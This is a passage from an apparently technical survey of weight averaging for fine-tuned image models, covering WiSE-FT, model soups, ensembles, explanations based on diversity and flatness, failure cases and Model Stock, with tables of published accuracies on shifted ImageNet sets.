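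The average also tends to agree with the better model. When the zero-shot model and the probe disagreed on a shifted image, the average matched the zero-shot model more often, except on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet, it matched the probe more often. This is likely because the zero-shot model had a larger margin on average on shifted images, while the probe had a larger one on ImageNet. The margin is the difference between a model's highest and second-highest scores. For example, if the zero-shot model scores a drawing of a cat 5 for "cat" and 2 for "fox", and the probe scores it 3 and 4, their margins are 3 and 1. The average scores are then 4 for "cat" and 3 for "fox", which matches the zero-shot model's prediction.

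Combining CLIP with an unrelated network works almost as well as WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP and an EfficientNet-B6, which has a different architecture and shares no training with CLIP. The EfficientNet had an ID accuracy of 86.5%, close to that of the fine-tuned CLIP model, and averaged 62.3% on the five shifted sets. An equal mixture of the two averaged 75.9% on the shifted sets with an ID accuracy of 86.2%, both within a point of WiSE-FT. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining models with different errors. Shared pre-training mainly makes it possible to fit the combination into one network.

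### Spurious features and overconfidence

When the pre-trained and fine-tuned models make different errors, averaging their weights can help even on images that both get wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sorted test images by whether the pre-trained, fine-tuned and averaged models classified them correctly. On all five shifted ImageNet sets, the averaged model correctly classified a substantial number of images that both other models got wrong. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, these images outnumbered the averaged model's net gain over the better of the other two models, so it must also have misclassified many images that the better model got right.

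Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing invariant features, such as an animal's shape, which are associated with a class everywhere, from spurious features, such as the background, which are associated with it in the training images but not reliably elsewhere. In their example, the training photographs show black dogs indoors, spotted cows on grass and brown camels on sand. One model has learned shape and background, the other has learned shape and fur, and both are tested on an image of a brown dog on grass.

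| Scores for a brown dog on grass | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but about different classes, so averaging halves each mistake and leaves the evidence from shape intact.

Their theory extends this to many features and three classes. In the training data, every spurious feature matches the class. On shifted data, each spurious feature has probability p of taking the value typical of a class drawn at random from the three, and otherwise it still matches. A larger p means a larger shift.

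We can calculate the size of the effect in a simplified version, where a class's score is the number of features that point to it. Suppose p = 0.9 and each model has learned two invariant and three spurious features, with no overlap between the models. Each spurious feature points to the right class with probability 0.4 and to each wrong class with probability 0.3. If ties break at random, a single model misclassifies 13.5% of images. The combined model has four invariant and six spurious features, the same proportion, but misclassifies only 2.7%, because more spurious features must point to the same wrong class by chance for that class to win.

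If the theory is right, a large and varied collection of spurious features does less harm than a few, which contradicts the usual advice to remove them. Lin and colleagues confirm the theory on coloured digits with several spurious features built in, but their evidence from real photographs is weaker. They present heat maps in which the pre-trained and fine-tuned models respond to different parts of an image and the averaged model responds to more of them. The images that only the averaged model gets right also fit the theory, but they could occur whenever two models rank the correct class second behind different wrong ones, whatever features they use.

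The account also predicts that the combination can fail when one model's scores are much larger than the other's. In the dog example, multiplying the second model's scores by a factor k gives totals of 0.4 + 0.4k for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0.6k for camel. The combination is right only while k is between 0.5 and 2. Outside that range, it repeats the mistake of the model with the larger scores. Lin and colleagues found that the pre-trained model's confidence matched its accuracy well on shifted data, while the fine-tuned model was highly overconfident. This overconfidence biases the combination towards the fine-tuned model's mistakes.

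This seems to conflict with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that the zero-shot model has larger margins on shifted images. But they measured those margins on linear probes, and full fine-tuning may inflate scores more. Overconfidence is also relative to accuracy, so a model can have smaller margins and still be more confident than its accuracy justifies.

Lin and colleagues propose a remedy, BANG ("balanced averaging"), that changes only the fine-tuning step. It uses label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in the given label, and Mixup, which trains it on blends of two images and their labels. Both discourage extreme scores. BANG raised average accuracy on the five shifted ImageNet sets by about 1.9 points over plain WiSE-FT. Label smoothing and Mixup may also improve the fine-tuned model in other ways, so some of this gain may not come from a better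 balance between the two models.

### The disagreement over iWildCam

The pre-trained model performs poorly on iWildCam, so WiSE-FT, which relies on that model, might be expected to fail there. The dataset contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, and the OOD test images come from cameras that took none of the training images. The usual score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

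Two teams tried α = 0.5 on iWildCam after full fine-tuning and got opposite results. The second result comes from *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which mainly proposes another fine-tuning method, GMixout.

| F1 on iWildCam (ID / OOD) | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Interpolated, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
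| Wortsman and colleagues | 15.1 / 15.5 | 52.1 / 39.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | 11.5 / 12.7 | 46.5 / 36.4 | 38.6 / 31.1 |

Interpolation raised the OOD score by 6.2 points in one study and lowered it by 5.3 in the other. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues label their interpolation results micro F1, which weights species by how common they are, and their other results macro F1. The zero-shot values are the same under both labels, so one label is probably a mistake and the comparison in the table is still valid.

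They link the failure to CLIP's poor zero-shot performance on these images. On DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, interpolation improved their results too. After fine-tuning on photographs, for example, it raised average accuracy on drawings, paintings and clip art from 60.2% to 68.9%, above the zero-shot model's 65.8%. But a weak zero-shot model cannot fully explain the failure, because CLIP was nearly as weak in the study that found a gain. Wortsman and colleagues also report a gain on satellite photographs from the FMoW dataset, where zero-shot accuracy in the worst region was 23.8%. Interpolation raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy there from 46.0% to 49.5%.

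The set-ups differed in several other ways. Wortsman and colleagues used ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels by default and wrote class descriptions specifically for iWildCam. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/16 and the generic description "a photo of a" followed by the class name, which gives a cruder starting head. They trained for 20 passes over the data, while the earlier study's default was ten, and picked the learning rate with the best ID performance from values between 0.00001 and 0.01. Longer training or larger steps could have moved the weights further from their starting values, which would make the average less likely to behave like a mixture of the two models' outputs.

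Another result from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues supports this kind of explanation. They also interpolated between the zero-shot model and models fine-tuned in other ways. All of these lost OOD score at α = 0.5, but by very different amounts. Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pre-trained values during training, lost 1.9 points, while LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, lost 12.7. The zero-shot model was the same each time, so much of the loss depends on how fine-tuning changed the weights.

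The negative result is also limited to α = 0.5. The fine-tuned model's OOD score was almost 24 points above the zero-shot model's, and the pattern across the six ImageNet models would suggest a value closer to 1. That pattern may not apply to iWildCam, because in the run by Wortsman and colleagues the fine-tuned model's lead was just as large, yet α = 0.5 came within 0.3 points of the best value. Testing the smaller model over the full range of α, with both kinds of class description, would show whether 0.5 was a poor choice or interpolation itself fails there. Until then, anyone using WiSE-FT on images that CLIP classifies badly should at least compare the mixture with the plain fine-tuned model on held-out ID images. This check would have revealed the problem in the study by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues without any shifted data, since the ID score fell by 7.9 points.

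## Averaging many fine-tuned models

WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the pre-trained model it came from. Several fine-tuned models can also be averaged with one another, either checkpoints from one training run or the final weights of separate runs that started from the same pre-trained model. Checkpoints take almost no extra compute, because a single run produces them all. Separate runs take much more, but *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation* (Xu, 2023) describes averaging them as more effective.

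### Averaging within one run

Three rules for averaging within a run are in common use. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes checkpoints at regular intervals, for example after each pass over the data, and keeps their plain mean. If θ̄ is the mean of the first n checkpoints and θ is the next one, the update is

θ̄ ← (n·θ̄ + θ) / (n + 1)

SWA normally goes with a constant or cyclical learning rate, which keeps the weights moving so that the checkpoints differ. An exponential moving average (EMA) instead updates the average at every training step:

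θ̄ ← d·θ̄ + (1 − d)·θ

The decay d is slightly below 1. With d = 0.999, a step's influence halves about every 700 steps, so the average mostly reflects recent weights. SWAD ("stochastic weight averaging densely") takes a plain mean, as SWA does, but over every step in a chosen window. The window opens when the loss on held-out images stops falling and closes when that loss starts to rise, which keeps overfitted weights out of the average. None of the three rules changes the training, and each produces a single network of the usual size.

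The WiSE-FT experiments suggested that averaging weights within a run helps, since a running average was the only other method to reach the WiSE-FT curve. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested SWA and EMA on CLIP ViT-B/32 with two learning rates and three learning-rate schedules. Both methods could improve a single run. Averaging three runs that already used SWA or EMA improved the result again, so averaging separate runs still helps after averaging within each run.

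However, the benefits of averaging within a run and across runs seem to overlap. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-G/14, a much larger model, they kept one EMA with a decay of 0.999 and another with 0.9999999, which weights all the steps of such a short run almost equally. The heavier smoothing generally gave the best single models, but the lighter smoothing gave better results once they averaged several runs, possibly because heavy smoothing already provides some of the benefit of averaging across runs.

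In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. Averaging the checkpoints from the last five epochs (passes over the data) usually gave slightly higher accuracy than even the best of the five. The gain tended to be larger for models with a wide gap between training and test accuracy, so averaging may reduce overfitting. Some of the weaker models got slightly worse. The test images came from CIFAR-100 itself, so the result concerns ID accuracy and does not show how much within-run averaging adds on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-A.

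### Uniform and greedy soups

People who fine-tune a model usually train it several times with different settings, keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out images and throw the rest away. A model soup averages the weights of several versions instead. If S is the set of chosen models, the soup is

θ_S = (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} θ_i

A uniform soup includes every model in the pool. One badly trained model can ruin it, so Wortsman and colleagues mainly recommend a greedy soup, which works as follows:

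1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average the next model with those already in the soup, giving each the same weight, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy has not fallen. Otherwise leave it out for good.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list ends.

Here is a hypothetical run with four models.

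| Candidate | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the soup with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 80.0% | start |
| B | 79.8% | 80.6% | keep |
| C | 79.5% | 80.4% | leave out |
| D | 77.0% | 80.7% | keep |

The final soup is the average of A, B and D. Model C is better than D on its own, but it adds less to the models already in the soup.

A greedy soup is at least as accurate as the best single model on the held-out images, because it starts from that model and adds another only if accuracy on those images doesn't drop. This isn't guaranteed on other images, especially shifted ones. Wortsman and colleagues held out about 2% of the training images for choosing the soup, because the ImageNet validation set serves as the test set. The choice therefore uses only in-distribution data.

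Another method, the learned soup, gives each model its own weight in the average and finds those weights by gradient descent on the held-out images. This requires loading all the models into memory at once, which is difficult for large networks.

### Results for very large models

ViT-G/14, pre-trained on three billion labelled images from JFT-3B, is a demanding test of averaging because its individual fine-tuned models are already so accurate. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it 58 times on ImageNet, varying the learning rate, schedule, loss function and data augmentation. The greedy soup kept 14 of the 58 models.

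| ViT-G/14 | Best single model on held-out images | Best single result on each test set | Greedy soup | Gain over the model chosen on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.72% | 90.78% | 90.94% | +0.22 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 83.76% | 84.31% | 84.22% | +0.46 |
| ImageNet-R | 95.04% | 95.04% | 95.46% | +0.42 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 73.16% | 73.73% | 74.23% | +1.07 |
| ObjectNet | 78.20% | 79.03% | 78.52% | +0.32 |
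| ImageNet-A | 91.75% | 92.16% | 92.67% | +0.92 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 84.38% | 84.68% | 85.02% | +0.64 |

The paper's opening table compares the soup's 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% average on the shifted sets with 90.78% and 84.68% for the "best model" of the search. The "best model" figures come from the third column, where models are chosen using the test sets, so nobody could have picked such a model in practice. They may also belong to two different models, since one is the highest ImageNet accuracy of any run and the other is the highest average on the shifted sets. The fair comparison is with the second column, and it makes the soup's advantage larger, at 0.64 points on the shifted sets instead of 0.34.

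Averaging the models raises accuracy on all five shifted sets, and the gain is statistically significant on all but ObjectNet, but it is small. Google's earlier fine-tuned ViT-G had a mean accuracy of 82.06% on these sets, compared with 85.02% for the averaged model. Of that improvement of almost three points, 2.3 came from better fine-tuning of a single model and 0.6 from averaging.

Results for BASIC-L are similar. The single model chosen on held-out images had an ID accuracy of 90.83% and averaged 85.63% on the five shifted sets, while a greedy soup made from 20 fine-tuned models reached 90.98% and 86.40%. One of the 20 models had a slightly higher average on the shifted sets than the soup, 86.54%, but again, finding it would have required testing on the shifted images.

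### The pool of 70 public models

The gains are larger for CLIP ViT-B/32. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned this model 72 times on ImageNet with randomly drawn settings, including a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.0001 and between four and sixteen passes over the data. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, tested the 70 public models. The OOD column gives the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

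| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 46.2% |
| Single model with the highest ID accuracy | 80.4% | 48.0% |
| Single model with the highest OOD accuracy | 78.1% | 50.7% |
| Single model with the lowest ID accuracy | 75.0% | 38.6% |
| Single model with the lowest OOD accuracy | 76.5% | 36.7% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.7% |
| Uniform soup | 79.9% | 51.4% |

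All 70 models share the same pre-trained weights and training images, but their OOD accuracy spans 14 points, while their ID accuracy spans little more than five. Fine-tuning lowered the OOD accuracy of the least robust model by 9.5 points and raised that of the most robust one by 4.5. With a spread this wide, it is easy to overstate a soup's gain, because its size depends on which single model the soup is compared with.

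Someone with only ordinary ImageNet images would pick the model with the highest ID accuracy. Compared with that model, the greedy soup gains 2.7 points of OOD accuracy and 0.6 points of ID accuracy. Since ID accuracy hardly changes, most of the OOD gain is effective robustness. But the single model with the highest OOD accuracy has the same accuracy as the greedy soup on the shifted sets. The soup is 2.9 points more accurate on ImageNet, so its effective robustness is lower than that model's.

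The 2.7-point gain is the relevant one for a user who has no labelled images from the shifted sets and therefore cannot tell which of the 70 models is the most robust. The gain of zero means that one ordinary training run, with the right settings, was as accurate on the shifted sets as the greedy soup. The soup reached that accuracy without anyone knowing the right settings, and it also kept a high ID accuracy.

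Even the 2.7-point gain depends on which single model happened to score highest on the held-out images. In the tests by Wortsman and colleagues, the model with the second-highest ID accuracy was only half a point behind the first on ImageNet, but its accuracy on the shifted sets was 43.9%, four points lower. If a slightly different set of held-out images had put that model first, the same soup's OOD gain would have been almost seven points. It would be fairer to report the soup's gain over several of the top single models, or over their average.

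The uniform soup is the only entry in the table that beats every individual model on the shifted sets, where it is 0.7 points more accurate than the best one. On ImageNet, it is 0.5 points less accurate than the best individual model. The greedy procedure adds a model only if it doesn't lower ID accuracy, and for CLIP it kept just five. When Wortsman and colleagues ran it with the models in random order, ID accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.8% and OOD accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.3%. Choosing models strictly by ID accuracy therefore seems to reduce robustness, though the differences are small.

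A soup can be useful with fewer than 70 models. The following experiment from the same paper averages three models that differ only in the strength of their data augmentation, at two learning rates. The OOD columns again show the average over the five shifted sets.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ID, learning rate 0.00003 | OOD, learning rate 0.00003 | ID, learning rate 0.00001 | OOD, learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
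| Weak augmentation | 76.4% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.0% |
| Medium augmentation | 78.8% | 43.6% | 79.5% | 46.7% |
| Strong augmentation | 79.1% | 43.8% | 79.3% | 46.6% |
| Soup of the three | 80.2% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 49.8% |

At the lower learning rate, three runs come within a point of the greedy soup from the full pool on both measures. The lower rate also raises the OOD accuracy of each individual model by about three to five points, as much as averaging adds at the higher rate. Soups, like WiSE-FT, therefore appear to help most when the models were fine-tuned at a learning rate too high for robustness.

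Wortsman and colleagues plotted the WiSE-FT curve for each model in the pool. Both the uniform and the greedy soup had a better combination of ID and OOD accuracy than any of these curves offered. Applying WiSE-FT to the soup, by moving its weights part of the way back towards the starting weights, raised OOD accuracy further.

### Soups and ensembles of outputs

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, so it needs more compute at test time as models are added. The table compares soups with ensembles for the pool of 72, with OOD accuracy averaged over the same five sets.

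| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Networks to run per image | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 1 | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 1 | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 1 | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Learned soup | 1 | 80.89% | 51.07% |
| Learned soup, separate weights for each layer | 1 | 81.37% | 50.87% |
| Ensemble of all models | 72 | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | one per chosen model | 81.90% | 49.44% |

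The greedy ensemble chooses its members in the same way as the greedy soup but averages their scores instead of their weights, so it has to run every member on each image. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the ensemble was 0.9 points better than the soup on ImageNet but 1.3 points worse on the shifted sets. For ViT-G, the two had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, and the soup was 0.7 points better on the shifted sets, with significant differences on all of them except ImageNet-V2.

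The one clear advantage of ensembles is that their confidence matches their accuracy better than a single model's does. Wortsman and colleagues found no such improvement for soups. This matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide when a person should check its answer.

Distillation, which trains one network to copy an ensemble's outputs, is another way to avoid the compute needed to run the ensemble. At a learning rate of 0.00003, a network distilled from the three models with different augmentation reached 79.8% ID and 45.6% OOD, while a soup of the same three models reached 80.2% and 48.0%. Distillation also requires every member of the ensemble to process each training image, so it takes about as much compute as training the members.

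Soups and ensembles need the same amount of training, which accounts for most of the compute. According to *Learning Scalable Model Soup on a Single GPU* (2024), fine-tuning one CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet takes around four GPU hours, whereas building a soup takes less than one. At that rate, training a pool of 72 models takes almost 290 GPU hours. That is almost no extra compute for someone who was going to search for good settings anyway, but it is a lot for someone who already knows them and would otherwise train once.

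Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for when a soup does as well as an ensemble. For an equal average of two models, the difference in loss is roughly

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ (1/8) · (−L″ + κ²·V)

A negative value favours the soup. L″ is the second derivative of the soup's loss at the midpoint of the straight line between the two models. If the loss curves upwards there, L″ is positive, which favours the soup. V measures how much the two models' scores differ, as a variance across the classes to which the soup gives high probability. V is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble, but it is small if the models give similar scores or the soup is confident. The factor κ rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.

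The formula was tested on 21 pairs of models, at eleven positions along the line between each pair. With the highest learning rate, 0.0001, excluded, its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences and mostly had the right sign. The formula explains why a soup can replace an ensemble, but not why the ensemble is better than its members.

### Diversity and locality

Ramé and colleagues (2022) give such an explanation in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their method, DiWA, appeared at about the same time as model soups and also averages the weights from separate runs with a shared starting point. They split the averaged model's expected error on shifted data into four terms.

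Suppose that M runs use settings drawn at random in the same way, and that we measure the squared error of the prediction. The expected error of the averaged model is then

bias² + (1/M)·var + (1 − 1/M)·cov + O(Δ²)

with the first three terms averaged over the shifted images. The bias is the difference between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance, var, measures how far a single run's prediction typically lies from that average prediction. The covariance, cov, measures how far two runs tend to err in the same direction. These three terms give the error of an ensemble of outputs. The last term, called locality, is the price of averaging weights instead. Δ is the largest distance between any run's weights and the averaged weights, and the term grows roughly with its square.

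The error of a single run is bias² + var. Averaging M runs therefore lowers the expected error by

(1 − 1/M) · (var − cov)

minus whatever the locality term costs. As a hypothetical example, take bias² = 0.04, var = 0.06 and cov = 0.02. One run has an error of 0.10, two runs 0.08, five runs 0.068 and infinitely many 0.06. Five runs already bring 80% of the possible gain, which fits the good results of small soups.

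According to the formula, averaging cannot remove a mistake that every run makes, because that mistake is part of the bias. If all the fine-tuned models associate bird feeders with hummingbirds, their average will too. Ramé and colleagues expect averaging to help mainly when test images look different from the training images, which raises the variance, and much less when an association from the training data no longer holds, which raises the bias.

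The covariance term explains why averaging separate runs should work better than averaging checkpoints from one run. Neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same errors, so var − cov is small, and Falk and colleagues found only small gains from averaging the last five epochs. Wortsman and colleagues measured diversity more directly, as the angle between two models' weight updates. Pairs with a larger angle gained more from averaging, and changing the learning rate or augmentation as well as the random seed could produce larger angles.

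The theory applies only partly to actual soups. It describes squared error, not accuracy, and it assumes that the models are independent draws, whereas a greedy soup picks its members by their results. The locality term is known only to an order of magnitude, so the formula can't predict how far apart two models can be before their average fails.

### The flatness explanation

An older explanation is based on the shape of the loss. Small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss in a flat region but raise it sharply at the bottom of a narrow valley. If a shift in the data moves the valley slightly, the loss rises much less for a model in a wide valley than for one in a narrow valley. Xu describes SWA as a way to find flatter solutions that generalise better.

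If flatness were the main reason for the gains on shifted sets, other methods that favour flat regions should also produce gains there. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the obvious method to test, since it trains the weights so that the loss stays low in a small neighbourhood around them. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 with and without SAM, using two random seeds for each.

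| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, mean of two runs | 79.2% | 45.1% |
| SAM, mean of two runs | 79.6% | 43.8% |
| Soup of the two ordinary runs | 79.8% | 46.5% |
| Soup of the two SAM runs | 79.9% | 44.4% |

SAM raised ID accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered OOD accuracy by 1.3 points, while averaging two ordinary runs raised both. Flatness on the training data may therefore help ID accuracy, but it does not explain the soup's gain on the shifted sets. Averaging two SAM runs also raised OOD accuracy by only half as much as averaging the ordinary runs did, perhaps because the effects of SAM and averaging overlap or because the SAM runs were more alike.

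The experiment covers one model and two seeds per method, and other work has found different results. Xu reports that combining SAM with weight averaging improved OOD accuracy on handwritten and street-number digits and on PACS and VLCS, two collections that mix images from different sources. The evidence against the flatness explanation is therefore strongest for CLIP on the ImageNet sets, where the diversity explanation also has more direct support.

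Soups may also help for the simpler reason that they lie closer to the pre-trained weights than their ingredients do, as WiSE-FT models do. When two weight updates of equal length point in different directions, their average is shorter than either. It has 87% of their length at an angle of 60 degrees and 71% at 90 degrees. Closeness to the pre-trained weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the soups in the CLIP pool did better than any point on the single models' WiSE-FT curves.

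### A disagreement about similar updates

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 possible pairs from the pool of 70 with Model Stock, a method for combining two fine-tuned models. A substantial fraction of the merged models had lower ID and OOD accuracy than the better of their two ingredients. The pairs that improved on both tended to have updates pointing in similar directions, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if diversity helps.

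Wortsman and colleagues compared the merged model with the average accuracy of its two ingredients, whereas Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better one. If two models score 80% and 70% and the merged model scores 77%, that is a gain of two points by the first comparison and a loss of three by the second. The first study also left out learning rates of 0.0001 and above, whereas the second used the whole pool. Model Stock moves towards the pre-trained weights when two updates point in different directions, so it can lose ID accuracy on dissimilar pairs even where a plain average would not.

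Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested plain averages. They built a greedy soup that starts with the model with the best ID accuracy and adds another only if its update is similar enough to those already included, without measuring the accuracy of any mixture. It performed about as well as the ordinary greedy soup, so similarity is a useful way to exclude models that don't average well with the others. Diversity among the remaining models could still help. The formula from Ramé and colleagues includes both effects, since different runs lower the covariance but may also lie further apart.

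### Where averaging separate runs fails

Models from different starting points do not average well. As the previous section explained, networks trained separately from random weights fall to chance accuracy when averaged, even if they share an architecture and training data. Falk and colleagues pre-trained ten small vision transformers separately, seven on ImageNet's labels and three without labels, and fine-tuned each in 24 ways on CIFAR-100. Averaging across the ten pre-trained models gave at most 1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 100 classes, even after they used Git Re-Basin to reorder the units inside each network so that they matched. The ten pre-trained models were about 2,750 apart in weight space, while a fine-tuned model was on average only 325 from its own starting point.

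One way around this is to keep the runs close together throughout training. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) trains several networks from scratch and, every few steps, moves each network's weights slightly towards the average of all the networks' weights. At the end it averages the networks into one. The method raised the average accuracy of the networks by up to 0.8% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that training can preserve some diversity without letting the runs drift too far apart. It requires control over all the runs during training, so it can't be used on models that are already trained.

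Averaging can fail at high learning rates even when the models share a starting point. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate of one of two CLIP models from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the error rose along the line between the models' weights. In their experiments, averaging the models at the two ends of a range of settings usually beat the best single model within the range, but not when both learning rates were at least 0.0001. The greedy soup tends to leave out models trained at such high rates because their own accuracy is low, whereas a uniform soup includes every model. In a text classification test with learning rates up to 0.001, the uniform soup of BERT-large models scored 15.8 on one task, while the best single model scored 88.8.

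The results from Falk and colleagues, who built soups from models that differed in just one setting, fit this pattern. Averaging over random seeds sometimes helped, but averaging over the learning rate, the optimiser or the type of last layer almost always did harm. Their learning rates ran from 0.0001 to 0.003, so even the lowest was at the level where the CLIP soups began to fail. Models trained at 0.0001 ended about 90 units from their starting point, and those trained at 0.003 about 513. The optimisers differed even more, with an average distance of 448 units for AdamW and only 3 for plain stochastic gradient descent. An equal average of the two is therefore close to an AdamW model moved only halfway from its starting point.

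Dansereau, Sobral and colleagues (2023) got different results in a small reproduction, *Model soups to increase inference without increasing compute time*, which tested uniform and greedy soups on three kinds of network. The soups beat the best single model for a pre-trained vision transformer but did much worse than it for a ResNet and an EfficientNet. Their own variant, called a pruned soup, did better than both standard recipes.

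Soups can also work for networks other than transformers. ALIGN, one of the models in the original study, is an EfficientNet, and both its uniform and greedy soups beat the best of its 12 fine-tuned versions, the greedy one by half a point of ID accuracy. The network's design alone therefore cannot explain the failure. Pre-training is a more likely factor. Wortsman and colleagues found smaller gains for a ViT-B/32 pre-trained on ImageNet-22k than for CLIP with the same architecture and the same search. ImageNet-22k is smaller and less varied than CLIP's pre-training data.

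Another possible cause is batch normalisation, which ResNets and EfficientNets normally use, unlike vision transformers. Its layers store the mean and variance of their inputs during training, and these values no longer match the layers' inputs once the weights are averaged. SWA recomputes them by running some training images through the averaged network. Repeating the ResNet and EfficientNet tests with and without that step would show how much of the loss comes from the stored values rather than the averaged weights.

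## Merging one or two fine-tuned models

A soup from a pool of 70 models needs 70 training runs, and most people who fine-tune have only one or two fine-tuned models. Model Stock combines two fine-tuned models, while LiNeS and MonoSoup edit a single one. Like WiSE-FT, all three usually move the weights partway back towards their pre-trained values, but by different amounts in different parts of the network.

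### Where fine-tuned weights lie

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times and changed only the random seed, which affects such things as the order of the images. They then compared the weight updates layer by layer. Within a layer, all the updates had almost the same length l, and any two of them formed almost the same angle ψ. (The papers call this angle θ or α, but those letters already stand for the weights and the mixing coefficient.) For two different updates u₁ and u₂ of the same layer,

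u₁·u₁ = u₂·u₂ = l²  and  u₁·u₂ = l² cos ψ

Let μ be the average of infinitely many such updates. Every update then lies at the same distance from μ, l·√(1 − cos ψ). The fine-tuned models therefore form a thin shell around a centre, and averaging several of them gives a model closer to that centre. In the table, the average of all 50 runs approximates the true centre, and OOD accuracy is again the average over the five shifted sets (V2, R, Sketch, A and ObjectNet).

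| Runs averaged | Distance from the centre | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 79.7% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 80.2% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 7.4 | 80.4% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 80.5% | 48.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 80.6% | 48.9% |

Adding the second run gives more than half of the gain from all 50, roughly as the variance formula from Ramé and colleagues predicts. Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the centre, which gave weights that no training run had produced. These weights were also more accurate on ImageNet the closer they were to the centre.

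Another of their experiments helps show whether soups need models with different settings. Mixing two single runs from a greedy soup improved ImageNet accuracy. But when they first averaged 20 runs with different seeds for each of the two settings, mixing the two averages did not improve accuracy. A soup's gain in ID accuracy may therefore come more from cancelling random variation between runs than from the variety of settings. They did not report this test for the shifted sets.

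### The Model Stock factor

Averaging 50 runs is expensive, so Model Stock estimates the centre from two runs and the pre-trained weights. These three points define a plane, and the method takes the point of that plane nearest to μ. By symmetry, this point lies on the line from the pre-trained weights to the plain average, whose update is ū = (u₁ + u₂)/2. The nearest point on the line has the update t·ū, with

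t = (μ·ū) / (ū·ū)

The geometry above gives l² cos ψ for the numerator and l²(1 + cos ψ)/2 for the denominator, so

t = 2 cos ψ / (1 + cos ψ)

If the cosine is 0.2, t is 0.4/1.2 = 0.33 and the layer keeps a third of the averaged update, while at a cosine of 0.8, t is 1.6/1.8 = 0.89 and it keeps 89%. The layer keeps more when the cosine is higher because whatever two runs share probably comes from the data, and the rest from chance. With N runs the factor becomes N cos ψ / (1 + (N − 1) cos ψ), which is 0.71 for ten runs at a cosine of 0.2. The factor rises with N because averaging more runs cancels more of the noise, which reduces the need for the pre-trained weights.

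The factor t plays the same role as the mixing coefficient in WiSE-FT, but it is computed from the weights alone, without held-out images, and differs between layers. In CLIP, the last layer and the bias terms have small angles and keep most of their updates, while the large weight matrices move further back toward their pretrained values. Using one angle for the whole network instead of one per layer lowered accuracy on the five shifted sets from 48.8% to 46.4%.

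But getting closer to the centre does not fully explain the gain on shifted images. When Jang and colleagues merged two finished runs, Model Stock had an OOD accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for the plain average. Its weights were 7.6 units from the centre, about as far as the average of three runs, which reached 48.2%. The centre itself reached 48.9%, so Model Stock was more accurate than the point it approximates. The obvious difference is that Model Stock's weights are closer to the pre-trained ones.

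Jang and colleagues' maps of test error fit this interpretation. On each of the five shifted sets, the lowest error lay between the centre and the pre-trained weights. For ImageNet-V2 it was near the point of lowest error for ImageNet, and for ImageNet-A it was much closer to the pre-trained weights. They accept that no single ratio suits every shift.

### Plain averaging and Model Stock from the same checkpoints

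Buades and Lisani applied both methods to the two fine-tuned models in the opening example, so the effect of averaging can be separated from the effect of moving back towards the pre-trained weights.

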